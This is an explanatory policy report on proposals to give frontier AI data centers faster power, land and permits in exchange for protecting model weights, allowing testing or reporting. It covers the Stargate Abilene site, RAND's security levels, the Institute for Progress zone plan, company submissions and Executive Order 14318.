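# Proposals to trade fast-tracked power and permits for high-security AI data centers

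## What data centers lack and what governments want from them

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. The largest draw as much electricity as a city, and in the United States their builders can wait years for it. The federal government controls some of what builders need, because it owns land, issues permits and helps finance power plants. Officials want the most capable models to be hard to steal, and they want to test those models and receive reports on them. Under several proposals, and an executive order that President Biden signed in January 2025, builders who meet conditions on security, testing or reporting would get land, permits or power sooner.

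The proposals mostly concern frontier AI data centers, meaning sites able to train a model that matches or exceeds the best of its time. Their builders hope to shorten the time to power, which is the period from choosing a site to having enough electricity there to run the data center.

### Electricity, equipment and approvals

Stargate Abilene, a campus of eight buildings in Texas, houses computers for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts its full size at 1.2 gigawatts (GW), which *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) compares to the peak demand of 313,000 median American homes. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the computing hardware accounts for about 824 megawatts (MW) of this, with the rest going to cooling, lighting and other uses. Published figures use both measures, so the same site can look a third smaller in one source than in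 another. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Abilene third by hardware power alone in November 2026, after the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle (1,037 MW) and Elon Musk's Colossus 2 (946 MW). These are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about one in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

Land clearing at Abilene began at the end of May 2024. The first building was running about sixteen months later, and by September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI thinks the last two started up around November, but Oracle gave no date. The early start owed much to a 200 MW substation already on the site, which dated from 2022 and was enough for the first two buildings. The 1 GW substation for the rest of the campus was still incomplete in January 2026.

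Crusoe, the company building the campus, added on-site generation to its grid supply. On-site generation means power plants beside a data center that supply it directly, so it depends less on a grid connection. According to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, Crusoe ordered gas turbines and began clearing ground for them in December 2024, applied for a state air permit the next month, and finished 360 MW of gas capacity in January 2026. Cleanview interprets the turbines as a way to start large training runs before the full grid connection is ready, and to provide backup afterward.

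Gillett attributes the grid's slowness to trouble delivering electricity where data centers need it, and says America has enough electricity for them. Rob Gramlich, who heads the consulting firm Grid Strategies, gave two more reasons in an interview for *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A utility has to study how a new customer will affect thousands of connected parts, and the industry had fallen out of practice at building after demand barely grew for 25 years. New transmission lines take longest. In a 2025 paper, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the average at ten years and noted that annual construction had dropped from 4,000 miles in 2013 to about 500.

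Data center companies typically ask for power within two years. A utility that cannot serve them reliably will usually make them wait, or offer a provisional connection that it may interrupt when the grid runs short. Osmonbekov also cites a median of five years from connection request to commercial operation for power plants that opened in 2025. That wait affects data centers only indirectly, by delaying the new supply they need.

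Some of the demand in the queue is not real. According to TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?*, developers have requested 1,066 GW of grid connections for US data centers, equal to about 83% of the country's utility-scale generating capacity, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to serving about 28% of the requested amount. Many developers file one project with several utilities to see which can deliver first. Others are speculators who hope to sell land with a grid connection. When the utility Exelon began to require financial commitments, the data center load it rated highly probable fell from 18 GW to about 11 GW. A government that gave projects priority would also have to work out which ones were serious.

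Developers who generate their own power to avoid waiting for a grid connection still have to wait for equipment. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported in July that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. Crusoe had its first turbines running about a year after ordering them, but a developer who orders now may wait longer. Crusoe's GE Vernova turbines are a smaller type derived from jet engines. These are also in short supply, with turbine blades especially scarce, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Transformers, which change the voltage of the current, are slow to arrive too. In a Wood Mackenzie survey from the second quarter of 2025, reported by Power Magazine, large transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and those that step up the voltage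 of a generator's output took 144. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* concludes that going off-grid may ease delays over permits and connections but uses many of the same scarce components.

Data centers need approvals from several levels of government, and the federal government controls only some of them. Texas decided on the air permit for Abilene's turbines. Towns and counties control land use, and some refuse to allow data centers. Epoch AI noted that Lordstown, Ohio, where a small Stargate site is under way, has banned future ones. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) listed local opposition, along with shortages of equipment and skilled labor, as a threat even to projects backed by large technology companies.

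Federal approval matters where a project uses federal land or money, or needs a federal permit. The main law is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to review environmental effects before major federal actions such as leasing federal land. A full review can take years. A categorical exclusion is a class of actions that an agency has exempted from detailed NEPA review because the agency has found that they normally do no significant harm. FAST-41, named after a title of a 2015 transportation act, is a federal program that coordinates the permits of large projects and publishes a timetable for them, but it does not change the legal standards for each permit. None of these federal tools can overrule a town's ban or speed up the delivery of a transformer.

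### Developer, operator and AI company

A large site involves three kinds of company, which may sign different contracts. The developer finds the land, arranges the power and puts up the buildings. The operator runs the facility. The AI company trains its models there or serves them to customers. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe builds and co-owns the campus and leases it to Oracle, which operates it and rents the computing power to OpenAI, according to Sacra's *Unmentioned Stargate partner*.

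Sources use the word "operator" differently. Sacra calls Oracle the operator. Cleanview lists Crusoe as both developer and operator, and Oracle as leaseholder and operator of the cloud infrastructure. Epoch AI treats Oracle as the owner of the chips but not the operator of the facility. These descriptions are compatible if Crusoe manages the power, cooling and gates while Oracle manages the servers. The distinction matters for a security agreement because Crusoe would then be responsible for guards and fences and Oracle for the servers, and neither company decides which OpenAI employees may handle a model.

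One corporate group can also fill several roles. In Milam County, Texas, a SoftBank subsidiary is building and will operate another Stargate site, SoftBank will own the hardware, and OpenAI will use it. The parties also change, as they did at Abilene, which OpenAI had planned to enlarge to 2.1 GW before it sent that capacity elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft took over the adjoining project, with Crusoe still the developer and plans for a new on-site power plant. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* names Microsoft as the chips' owner and likely user.

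If Crusoe had obtained a federal lease for the expansion in return for promises about the safety of OpenAI's models, the buildings would now hold Microsoft's chips and the promises would concern a company that had left. Such an agreement therefore has to specify whether the duties bind the builder or pass to each new tenant. A developer who signs early may not yet know who the AI company will be.

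### Model weights, and what a thief saves

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that the weights deserve special protection because they embody the computing time, the data, and the researchers' improvements that went into training. A rival would have to obtain all of these to build an equally good model, while a thief with a copy of the weights needs only computers to run the model on and knowledge of its architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights themselves.

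Stealing a model saves a thief the cost of training it. According to figures RAND cited, training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). For the price of training GPT-4, a thief could have had it produce more than 15 trillion tokens. Both models are now old, but the gap between training and running costs does not depend on these figures. The thief also escapes supervision. A company that serves a model over the internet can refuse requests and watch for abuse, but it can do neither with a stolen copy.

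Protecting the weights in a data center does not protect copies kept elsewhere or the know-how behind the models. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said that AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their researchers' own machines, but expected the practice to shrink. Conditions that cover only the data center would miss those copies. Know-how is even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that it is spread across source code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can give some of it away. Data center security also cannot keep a model's weights secret if the company publishes them for anyone to download.

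### RAND's five security levels

Most of the proposals need a way to specify how much protection is enough, and they usually take their terms from the same 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, compiled 38 ways an attacker might get at weights, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker a system should stop. The lists of locks, checks and procedures are means of reaching each level.

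| Level | What the system should withstand | Who might attempt it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, or more experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attacks, of moderate effort or without a chosen target | Professional individual hackers; capable groups that give the target low priority |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates and by insiders | Leading criminal hacker groups, terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
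| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The most capable states, in the handful of operations that matter most to them |

RAND defines a system at any of the first four levels as one that can "likely" thwart its attackers, and an SL5 system as one that could "plausibly" be claimed to do so. The experts also agreed less as the levels rose. They largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, but beyond that some thought the SL3 measures would already stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND offered its lists of measures as rough benchmarks and expressly not as a standard that an inspector could enforce. A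 government that wrote "SL4" into a contract would still have to define what counts as meeting it.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project developing a standard for that level, states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier AI companies falls short of it. At SL4 the most critical protections must be built into hardware, which may change how builders set up a data center, and SL5 would require rethinking how it is built. Some of this work could take years, so a developer would need to know about such a requirement while still planning the site.

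Besides worrying about theft, officials want to know what a model can do, such as whether it would help someone carry out a cyberattack. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, is responsible for testing models for national security risks. It was called the AI Safety Institute (AISI) until 2025. Testing requires access to the model but depends very little on the building where it runs, so a testing condition falls on the AI company, which may have no part in the lease or the permit.

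### The exchange as three questions

Government help is useful to a developer only if it removes the delay that is holding up the site. A quick environmental review does little for a project that lacks transformers, and federal land far from a high-capacity power line may take longer to develop than private land with a substation.

The proposals differ in what they require. Guarding a campus against criminals and insiders takes far less work than redesigning it to withstand attacks by a leading state. Letting CAISI test a model, or filing a report, is a different kind of burden and falls on a different company.

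The better a developer's alternatives to a deal, the less a government can demand for its help. Crusoe began work at Abilene seven months before the January 2025 order and got the site running with an older substation, a state permit and gas turbines. Other developers can build abroad, and IFP pointed to the Gulf states, which court AI companies with cheap fuel and public investment. AI companies can also move, as OpenAI did when it gave up the Abilene expansion. The gas-turbine route, at least, is likely to get slower, because GE Vernova is now taking reservations for 2031.

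## The case for exchanging speed for security, and who has made it

IFP made the fullest case for the exchange in early 2025, in the last part of the series *Compute in America*. It proposed "Special Compute Zones", regions of the United States where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 GW. A cluster is a group of linked computers that can work on a single job, such as training a model, and one this size would probably span several data centers. The government would speed up permits, help finance the power plants and give the builders' equipment orders priority. In return, the companies would have to secure their models against the most sophisticated attackers.

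A 5 GW cluster would have been about fifty times the size of the largest then in existence. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly wanted a single supercomputer that big as early as 2028. No campus in Epoch AI's ranking is near that size yet, so a security condition that applied only inside the zones would protect future models but not those that companies hold elsewhere today.

### Five executive actions and a condition

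IFP wanted the president to act without waiting for Congress, in five ways:

1. Appoint an "AI data center czar" to coordinate the agencies involved.
2. Survey federal land and existing energy sites that could host a zone.
3. Use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industrial supply for national defense, to speed up permits and put turbines and transformers for data centers ahead of other orders.
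4. Create categorical exclusions so that federal loans can pay for early work, such as design, before the full environmental review ends.
5. Start a program to make AI data centers much harder to steal from.

Companies can train a model almost anywhere with enough power, so the government could choose places where building is easy. IFP suggested federal land, retiring coal plants, nuclear sites and parts of the West with hot rock near the surface. Tim Fist, who directs IFP's work on emerging technology, wrote a shorter version of the proposal for rebuilding.tech, *Establishing Special Compute Zones*. He added that concentrating on a few places reduces the number of parties who have to agree and lets builders share the cost of power lines.

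The security condition would bind the builders, operators and users of a cluster, which is sensible because sites like Abilene divide control among three companies. All of them would start from existing federal security standards, which IFP admits are not enough against the strongest attackers. Besides speeding up power and permits, the government would supply some of the missing security. Intelligence officers would advise the companies, investigators would screen their staff, and a government team would stage test attacks on the sites to find weaknesses. The rebuilding.tech version includes the test attacks but sets no penalty for a company that fails them.

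IFP wrote this partly to criticize the January 2025 executive order. IFP thought the order's security terms were too weak and its clean-energy rule was too strict.

### The argument

Put as a chain of premises, the argument runs:

1. The theft of a frontier model would hurt the public more than the company that trained it.
2. A company that pays for strong security on its own falls behind its rivals.
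3. Faster access to energy is the most valuable thing Washington can give these companies.
4. Washington should therefore make that help depend on security.

Datta (2025) said in *Compute in America*, a talk on the series he co-wrote, that if the government can offer faster and more certain energy, "it can require adequate security in return."

### Who bears the cost of a theft

A company whose model is copied still has the model, and it may lose little revenue because its American customers are unlikely to switch to a version run by a foreign intelligence service. The public could lose a great deal. Anthropic (2025), in a March response to a White House request for ideas, pointed to one loss that would not appear in a company's accounts. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to slow the training of powerful models there. A thief who takes a finished model gets what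 those chips would have produced, so a single theft could badly damage the whole policy.

Companies do have their own money at stake. In the same submission, Anthropic put the value of individual AI systems in the high billions of dollars, which is reason enough to keep out criminals and dishonest employees. But when a state steals a model to use in hacking or weapons research, with no interest in selling it, the public loses more than the company does.

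Such a state gains only as much as the stolen model improves on those it could get for free, so the theft adds little if a free model is nearly as good. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone can download. In its own submission to the White House that March, OpenAI (2025) judged R1's reasoning to be at best on par with several American models, and described the American lead as narrow and shrinking. Anthropic found that R1 answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious, though it did not think R1 had capabilities that directly mattered for national security.

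The premise is thus strongest for a new model well ahead of anything published, and it weakens as the model ages. A condition based on it should apply wherever the newest weights are held. Both companies were also lobbying for policies that a close race with China would help justify. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips, and OpenAI wanted protection from state laws.

### The price of guarding a model alone

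IFP relied on RAND's 2024 report for the claim that companies spend too little on security. The report found that stopping sophisticated attackers would take much more investment than companies were on course to make. The explanation that companies hold back because they are racing each other is a plausible inference. Money spent on guards and specialized hardware can't be spent on chips, and strict limits on who may access the weights slow down the researchers who work with them.

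Other explanations fit the same facts. IFP itself named expertise as a problem alongside cost, because private companies generally don't know how to stop the best state hackers. Datta gave another account of the market failure, saying that companies would love to invest more but secure data centers take a lot of capital to build.

The right remedy depends on which of these explanations is correct. If companies are afraid of falling behind, any rule that binds all the rivals will solve the problem, whether it is a bargain or a law. If they lack expertise, the government's own engineers and investigators would help, since an earlier permit doesn't show a company how to keep out a foreign intelligence agency. If they lack capital, they need a loan. The proposal includes something for each case, but trading power for security directly addresses only the first problem.

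Under a voluntary bargain, each company decides for itself whether to accept. Suppose strong security delays a cluster by three months and a place in a zone saves twelve. A company that accepts opens nine months earlier than it otherwise would have. But a rival with its own gas turbines and a cooperative county may need no federal help, in which case it can skip the security and still open first. The companies that can do without the bargain may include the ones with the best models.

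### What faster power is worth

IFP called faster energy "the most valuable benefit the US can offer" to AI companies. By its figures, speed matters more than price. A data center built with Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading type a few years ago, cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year spread over four years. Electricity cost about $552 per chip a year, so halving its price would have saved the owner $276 per chip annually. Leaving a finished data center idle for one month would have wasted more than $900 of its value per chip.

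The companies' requests also show how badly they want power. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House for a national target of 50 GW of new capacity for AI by 2027. In October, OpenAI (2025) recommended that the United States add 100 GW of generating capacity every year, for all uses. The country added 51 GW in 2024, while China added 429 GW.

AI companies want power very much, but they may value other concessions more. In its March submission, OpenAI listed relief from state AI laws first among its proposals and infrastructure fourth. It also asked for permission to keep training on copyrighted works. Washington might get security commitments in exchange for concessions like these, which don't require turbines, although some would need an act of Congress.

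Washington may also be unable to deliver the speed it offers. Anthropic's July report, *Build AI in America* (2025), explains that a project needs every one of its approvals before it can run at full capacity. State and local zoning is among the most common reasons energy projects fail, and the federal government has few ways to speed it up except by offering its own land. In May, OpenAI (2025) told the Energy Department that it would have to study any offer before deciding whether even building on public land would save time. It would consider whether the offer included faster permits for power plants and quicker access to scarce equipment or a grid connection.

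The offer also loses value with time. The rebuilding.tech version concedes that market forces would eventually solve many of the energy problems, and that the government's contribution is to solve them sooner. Anthropic calculated that builders of clusters due to open in 2028 needed their approvals by 2026, because construction alone could take two years. A fast track still in the planning stage would come too late for those sites.

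### Would Washington refuse?

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the government is also willing to withhold help from a company that turns down the terms.

IFP's reasons for building at home make it hard to believe the government would refuse to help. IFP worried about losing clusters to the Gulf states and thought data centers abroad would be easier to steal from. If a company rejects the security terms, the government can either help anyway or refuse and risk the cluster being built where the weights are less safe. The companies understand this. Anthropic told the White House that American developers might have to move operations overseas if power ran short, and OpenAI warned that investors' money would flow to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party.

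Export controls give Washington some leverage over companies that might build abroad, because those companies would still need American chips and the government can limit how many leave the country. IFP mentioned the risk of tighter controls as a reason for companies to stay. The credibility of the government's threat to refuse help at home depends on its willingness to use those controls.

A softer version of the bargain, in which the government puts more secure projects at the front of the line, avoids much of this problem. Agencies have a limited number of people who can process permits, as Anthropic pointed out, and manufacturers can build only so many turbines a year, so the government has to choose an order in any case. It can favor secure projects without turning anyone away. A company that declines will still get its permit eventually, so the reward is smaller, but the government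 can plausibly withhold it.

### Precedents

Conditions on federal help are common, and IFP listed several that concern security. The 2022 CHIPS and Science Act pays companies to build semiconductor factories in the United States. Applicants had to certify that they would not expand certain advanced manufacturing in "countries of concern" such as China and would obey export controls. They also had to show how they would protect their manufacturing processes and research data. The Commerce Department can demand regular security reports and take money back from companies that break the terms.

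Security conditions have a longer history in grants for electricity grids. Under a 2009 program for "smart" grid equipment, every recipient had to carry out a cybersecurity plan. Under a program in the 2021 infrastructure law, investments "should be in alignment with" the power industry's security standards and the federal cybersecurity framework, which is looser wording than a requirement to meet them.

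The government therefore has precedent for attaching security terms to its help. The precedents are weaker support for this exchange, because they all involve money. Commerce can reclaim a grant from a chipmaker, but it is much harder to reclaim eighteen months that a data center saved on its permits, and nobody will tear down a finished power plant because a neighboring data center had poor security. The recipients also owned what they had to protect. A chipmaker guards its own factory and trade secrets, whereas a data center developer would be promising to guard model weights that belong to an AI company.

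A loan comes closest to the precedents. The rebuilding.tech version attaches its security terms to loans under the Defense Production Act, and a lender keeps some leverage over a borrower until the loan is repaid. It is less clear how many companies would want one. IFP noted that the big computing firms have strong enough balance sheets to invest heavily in energy themselves. Smaller firms are more interested. In its May letter, OpenAI asked for quick low-interest loans and purchase guarantees, particularly for newer entrants. A loan with security terms might therefore have appealed to OpenAI but not to Google.

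### What the developers asked for and what they offered

AI companies have published their own lists of requests, and these show how much of the bargain they were ready to propose themselves.

Anthropic came nearest to putting both halves of the exchange in one document, its March 2025 submission. It asked for quicker permits, faster approval of power lines and the use of federal land. It also urged the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and build up its ability to test powerful models for national security risks. It wanted NIST to write security standards specifically for AI clusters, and agencies to study what further protection highly autonomous models might need. It proposed federal contracts as an incentive for companies to improve their security, with the stricter requirements applying to systems that serve the government, but did not suggest using power or permits in the same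 way.

By July, Anthropic was no longer offering security in exchange for faster power and permits. In *Build AI in America*, it wanted the military and the Energy Department to lease land for data centers, and it wanted to let agencies complete part of the environmental reviews before anyone chose a site. It suggested that, as a last resort, the president might compel utilities to connect the most important clusters. Anthropic did not offer to protect model weights, allow testing or submit reports in return. It recommended cybersecurity requirements only for makers of imported grid equipment. The company also now expected a single model to need 2 GW for training in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028, whereas in March it had expected 5 GW by 2027.

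A company that leaves a concession out of its requests has not necessarily refused it, and it has little reason to offer one in return for something the government already seems eager to give. Anthropic had supported stronger security in March. When the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the faster permits, along with the plan's work on safety testing and security coordination. The company called export controls and transparency standards for AI development crucial next steps, but did not suggest making the permits conditional on them.

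OpenAI proposed zones similar to IFP's but offered something different in return. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI pitches AI economic zones for data center permitting* reports that, in the original version, states would speed up permits for data centers and power plants, and part of the computing power would go to local startups and businesses. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, thought it could also support public universities. OpenAI's March submission added tax incentives and exemptions from environmental review on national security grounds. In June OpenAI (2025) added apprenticeships and help with building schools and emergency services. Local opposition is a real obstacle to data centers, and these offers might win over a town that would otherwise vote against one, but a town council has no particular reason to ask for model weights to be guarded.

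In March OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the state legislatures and proposed an exchange with the federal government that offered companies a different benefit, protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. In return, the government would get information about participating companies' models and access to them "where appropriate". The Commerce Department would run the scheme, perhaps through a reworked AI Safety Institute, and would also share classified intelligence about threats. Because participation would be voluntary, the exchange would replace binding state duties with cooperation that a company could decline.

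Both companies were willing to put security conditions on data centers abroad, but neither proposed them for its own permits in Texas or Ohio. OpenAI suggested requiring sites in friendly countries to protect model weights and vet their staff. Buyers in less trusted countries would get advanced American chips only if they met the same requirements and added safeguards against smuggling. Anthropic wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before they could host more than 50,000 chips from American companies. Both proposals follow the same logic as IFP's, with chips in place of power.

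By October OpenAI was offering more on electricity. It told the White House that it designed its data centers to use less power when the grid was under strain, and that it was building new power plants whose surplus could supply nearby communities. It wanted regulators to connect large customers faster if they could reduce their demand at such times. Anthropic had listed the same arrangement as an option for utilities. So the developers already accept that a company can earn a faster connection by taking on an obligation, at least one that concerns the grid.

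The October submission also proposed a "Classified Stargate," which TechRepublic's *OpenAI Pushes White House For Major Energy Buildout* describes as privately funded data centers that the government would accredit for classified work. At these sites, the government would set security terms as a customer for its own secret work. OpenAI also wanted CAISI strengthened as the federal center for evaluating frontier models.

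The table leaves out proposals that only ask for speed.

| Proposer | What the company or site gets | What it gives | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, 2025 | Faster permits, priority for equipment and help with finance, for clusters of at least 5 GW | Protection of models against the most sophisticated attackers | Federal agencies, including a team that stages attacks |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Federal contracts | Stronger security for systems that serve the government | The agency that buys the system |
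| OpenAI, March 2025 | Relief from state AI laws, and classified threat intelligence | Voluntary access to models and information about them | The Commerce Department |
| OpenAI, March 2025, for sites abroad | Advanced American chips | Protection of weights, staff checks, safeguards against smuggling | No inspector named for individual sites |
| Anthropic, July 2025, and OpenAI, October 2025 | A faster grid connection | Lower electricity use when the grid is strained | Utilities and grid operators |

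Only IFP's row joins power for American sites to the protection of models.

### Speed as a cost

IFP treats speed as a benefit, but anyone who thinks AI is advancing faster than its makers can learn to control it will see speed as a danger. Better data center security doesn't reduce that danger, because even a perfectly secured model can do harm when its owner uses it.

The companies' accounts partly support this worry. Anthropic wrote in *Build AI in America* that models' capabilities grow predictably with the computing power and energy used to train them. OpenAI offered the rule of thumb that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Under that rule, each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the resources, so one extra cluster adds less to a large fleet than to a small one. But IFP had in mind tens to hundreds of gigawatts,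 which would mean many extra clusters.

The objection is stronger now that the companies have begun to share the worry. In September 2026, the news agency ANI reported, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. It would be odd for Washington to offer these companies a faster start in exchange for security while their leaders say that frontier AI development needs pacing.

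A company would give something in return for federal help only if the help let it open its cluster sooner. So defenders of the zones can't be entirely right if they reply that the clusters will be built anyway and that the bargain only makes them safer. Their reply is stronger when a company is choosing between countries. Suppose a company could open a cluster in the Gulf in 2029 or in Nevada in 2031, and federal help would bring the Nevada date forward to 2029. The help would then move the cluster to the United States without speeding up AI. It's hard to say how many projects fit that description. Abilene doesn't, because there was already a quick way to build it in the United States.

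A better reply is that slowing down depends on security. A lab that holds back a dangerous model achieves little if somebody steals the weights and runs them elsewhere. Fist argued in the rebuilding.tech version that developing models at home gives the United States the option of withholding them from its adversaries, and theft takes that option away. People who want frontier AI development to slow down therefore have good reason to want the security that IFP asks for. They object to giving faster power and permits in return. Washington could instead offer federal contracts, as Anthropic suggested, or cover part of the cost of the security. It could also favor capacity for serving customers over capacity for training. Anthropic expected frontier training to take 20 to 25 GW of the 50 GW that American AI would need by 2028.

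### A duty or a price

If a stolen model would endanger the public, its owner ought to guard it whether or not the owner needs a power line. The government shouldn't have to offer favors in exchange for basic precautions, just as it doesn't give a factory a faster permit for agreeing to install fire exits. A bargain also leaves gaps that a law would not, because it misses companies that build on private land with their own turbines and all the sites that are already running.

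IFP's own reasoning supports this objection. If companies neglect security because each fears falling behind the others, a rule that binds them all would remove that fear directly, without the government having to provide land or loans. Anthropic accepted the principle of a binding rule for testing, telling the White House that the government should require developers to test their models for critical national security risks if evidence of such risks emerged.

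A president can start a bargain under existing powers, while a general duty to protect model weights would probably need Congress. That is a practical reason to make the bargain in the meantime, but it doesn't show that a bargain is better than a law.

For the most demanding protections, though, a contract has an advantage over a law. Congress can hardly order every AI company to reach SL5, RAND's highest security level, when none of them yet knows how. A contract for a single site can require SL5, provide help from government engineers, and settle the design before construction begins.

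The two approaches can be combined. A law would require every frontier developer to protect against criminals and dishonest insiders, which companies have commercial reasons to do anyway. Faster access to power would be the reward for more expensive protection against states at the sites that hold the most capable models. A company that turned down the deal would still have its basic legal duties. The legal minimum would have to rise over time, however, because protection that only a few sites can manage now may be ordinary in five years. A company with a long lease shouldn't keep being rewarded for something the law has since come to require of everyone.

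## What the federal government can offer: land, permits, power equipment and finance

A company will pay for protection against foreign states only if the federal government can shorten its wait for power. The government has several tools for this, and each shortens a different delay.

The current rules for most of the tools come from Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. The order also revoked President Biden's order of January 2025.

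### Who qualifies under EO 14318

The order defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new electric load for AI work, such as training models or running finished ones. It then sets out four ways to become a "Qualifying Project", the status that opens up faster permits and federal finance:

- The sponsor commits at least $500 million in capital spending, as determined by the Secretary of Commerce.
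- The project adds more than 100 MW of electric load.
- The project protects national security.
- The Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

Any one of these is enough. A data center must need more than 100 MW to meet the definition, so almost all that do will qualify on load alone. The eight buildings at Abilene total 1.2 GW, an average of 150 MW each, so even a single building would pass. The $500 million test matters more for the other projects the order covers, including power lines, gas pipelines, and factories that make turbines, transformers or chips. None of the four routes depends on how well a company guards its models.

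The order divides the work among several agencies but puts no one in charge of the whole effort, a job IFP had wanted to give to a data center czar. The Interior, Energy and Defense Departments offer land, and Commerce organizes the finance. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revises pollution rules. Two smaller bodies, the Council on Environmental Quality and the Permitting Council, deal with exclusions and timetables.

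### Federal land

Building on federal land can spare a developer the search for a site and, in the best cases, the wait for a power line. Local governments also have less control over federal land than over private land.

IFP gave Hanford, in Washington State, as an example of a site that already has energy infrastructure. The government once made plutonium for nuclear weapons there, and the Energy Department still owns part of the land. It leases some to Energy Northwest, a utility consortium that runs the only operating nuclear power plant in the Pacific Northwest. Amazon is paying Energy Northwest to study small reactors, reportedly for a site nearby. A data center on land like this, or close to a major transmission corridor, could avoid the ten-year wait for a new line, but only if the existing line has spare capacity.

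Leasing federal land adds a delay because the lease triggers a NEPA review. A company that builds on private land with its own money and needs no federal permit doesn't go through NEPA. A two-year review would have taken longer than the sixteen months Crusoe needed to get the first building at Abilene running. Federal land therefore makes sense for a developer when the power line that comes with it saves more time than the review takes.

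EO 14318 tries to shorten the review. The Endangered Species Act requires agencies to consult wildlife officials before they approve work that may harm protected species. The order has agencies consult once about the next ten years of construction activities common to data centers, so that they do not have to start from scratch at each site. The EPA must identify polluted industrial land that developers could reuse, and had 180 days to write guidance on speeding up environmental reviews there.

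Departments offer land on different terms. Interior and Energy consult industry and then ask Commerce which sponsors should get their sites. The Defense Department leases land on military bases competitively, and only where a data center would not compromise the base's security. It could easily add a security requirement for the data center to this competition, because it already has to choose a winner and can write its terms into the lease.

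The government could also acquire new land. IFP examined a section of the Atomic Energy Act that lets the Energy Department buy, lease or condemn property, but only for the purposes of that act, which mainly concern nuclear materials and facilities. The section might cover a reactor site, but using it for a gas-powered data center would be hard to justify.

### Categorical exclusions

A categorical exclusion can cut an environmental review from months or years to weeks, according to IFP. In the 2022 fiscal year, more than 99.5% of federal highway projects used one. The share would probably be lower for data centers, since most highway projects are much smaller than a gigawatt campus.

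EO 14318 gave agencies ten days to list their existing exclusions that might help data centers. It also told the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, to work with them on new ones. Under a 2023 law, agencies can adopt each other's exclusions, so the Defense Department could use the Energy Department's. Those already cover moving a power line, storing energy, and installing solar panels on land disturbed by earlier construction.

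Actions can be excluded only if they normally do no significant harm. Relocating a power line may meet that requirement, but a gas plant big enough for a frontier data center probably doesn't, and a court could strike down an exclusion that covered one. So developers are more likely to get quick approval for pieces of a project than for all of it.

An exclusion also leaves every other environmental law in force. A project still has to comply with the Clean Water Act, and a reactor still needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. EO 14318 addresses some of these requirements by directing the EPA to change its rules on air, water and toxic substances where they affect qualifying projects, on both private and federal land. It also requires the Army to consider a nationwide permit, which would give standing permission for certain work in rivers and wetlands. These changes could help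 developers who don't build on federal land, but they take time. IFP pointed out that the first Trump administration lost many lawsuits that administrations usually win because it rushed to repeal regulations.

### FAST-41

FAST-41 removes a different delay, the time lost when agencies review parts of a project one after another. Under EO 14318, an agency tells the Permitting Council about a qualifying project. The council's director then has 30 days to designate it a "transparency project" and may publish its schedule on a public website, the Permitting Dashboard. The director can later make it a "covered project", which brings it fully into the program. If a project doesn't meet the usual criteria for covered status, the council may look for another way to qualify it under the statute.

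At a conference in February 2026, Emily Domenech, the council's director, described how this works. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Permitting Council Introduces Faster Data Center Permitting Process* (2026) reports that agencies used to treat the power plant, the transmission line and the data center as three projects. The council now puts all three on one timetable and runs the reviews in parallel. It also shares studies with state agencies so that state and federal agencies can start at the same time. Domenech was preparing to use the method on a geothermal-powered data center in California.

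She said the method saved 25% of the time per project. For federal reviews that would otherwise take two years, that would be six months. The figure is her own estimate of her agency's work, and she gave no list of projects to support it. It also covers only permitting, which may not be what delays the site.

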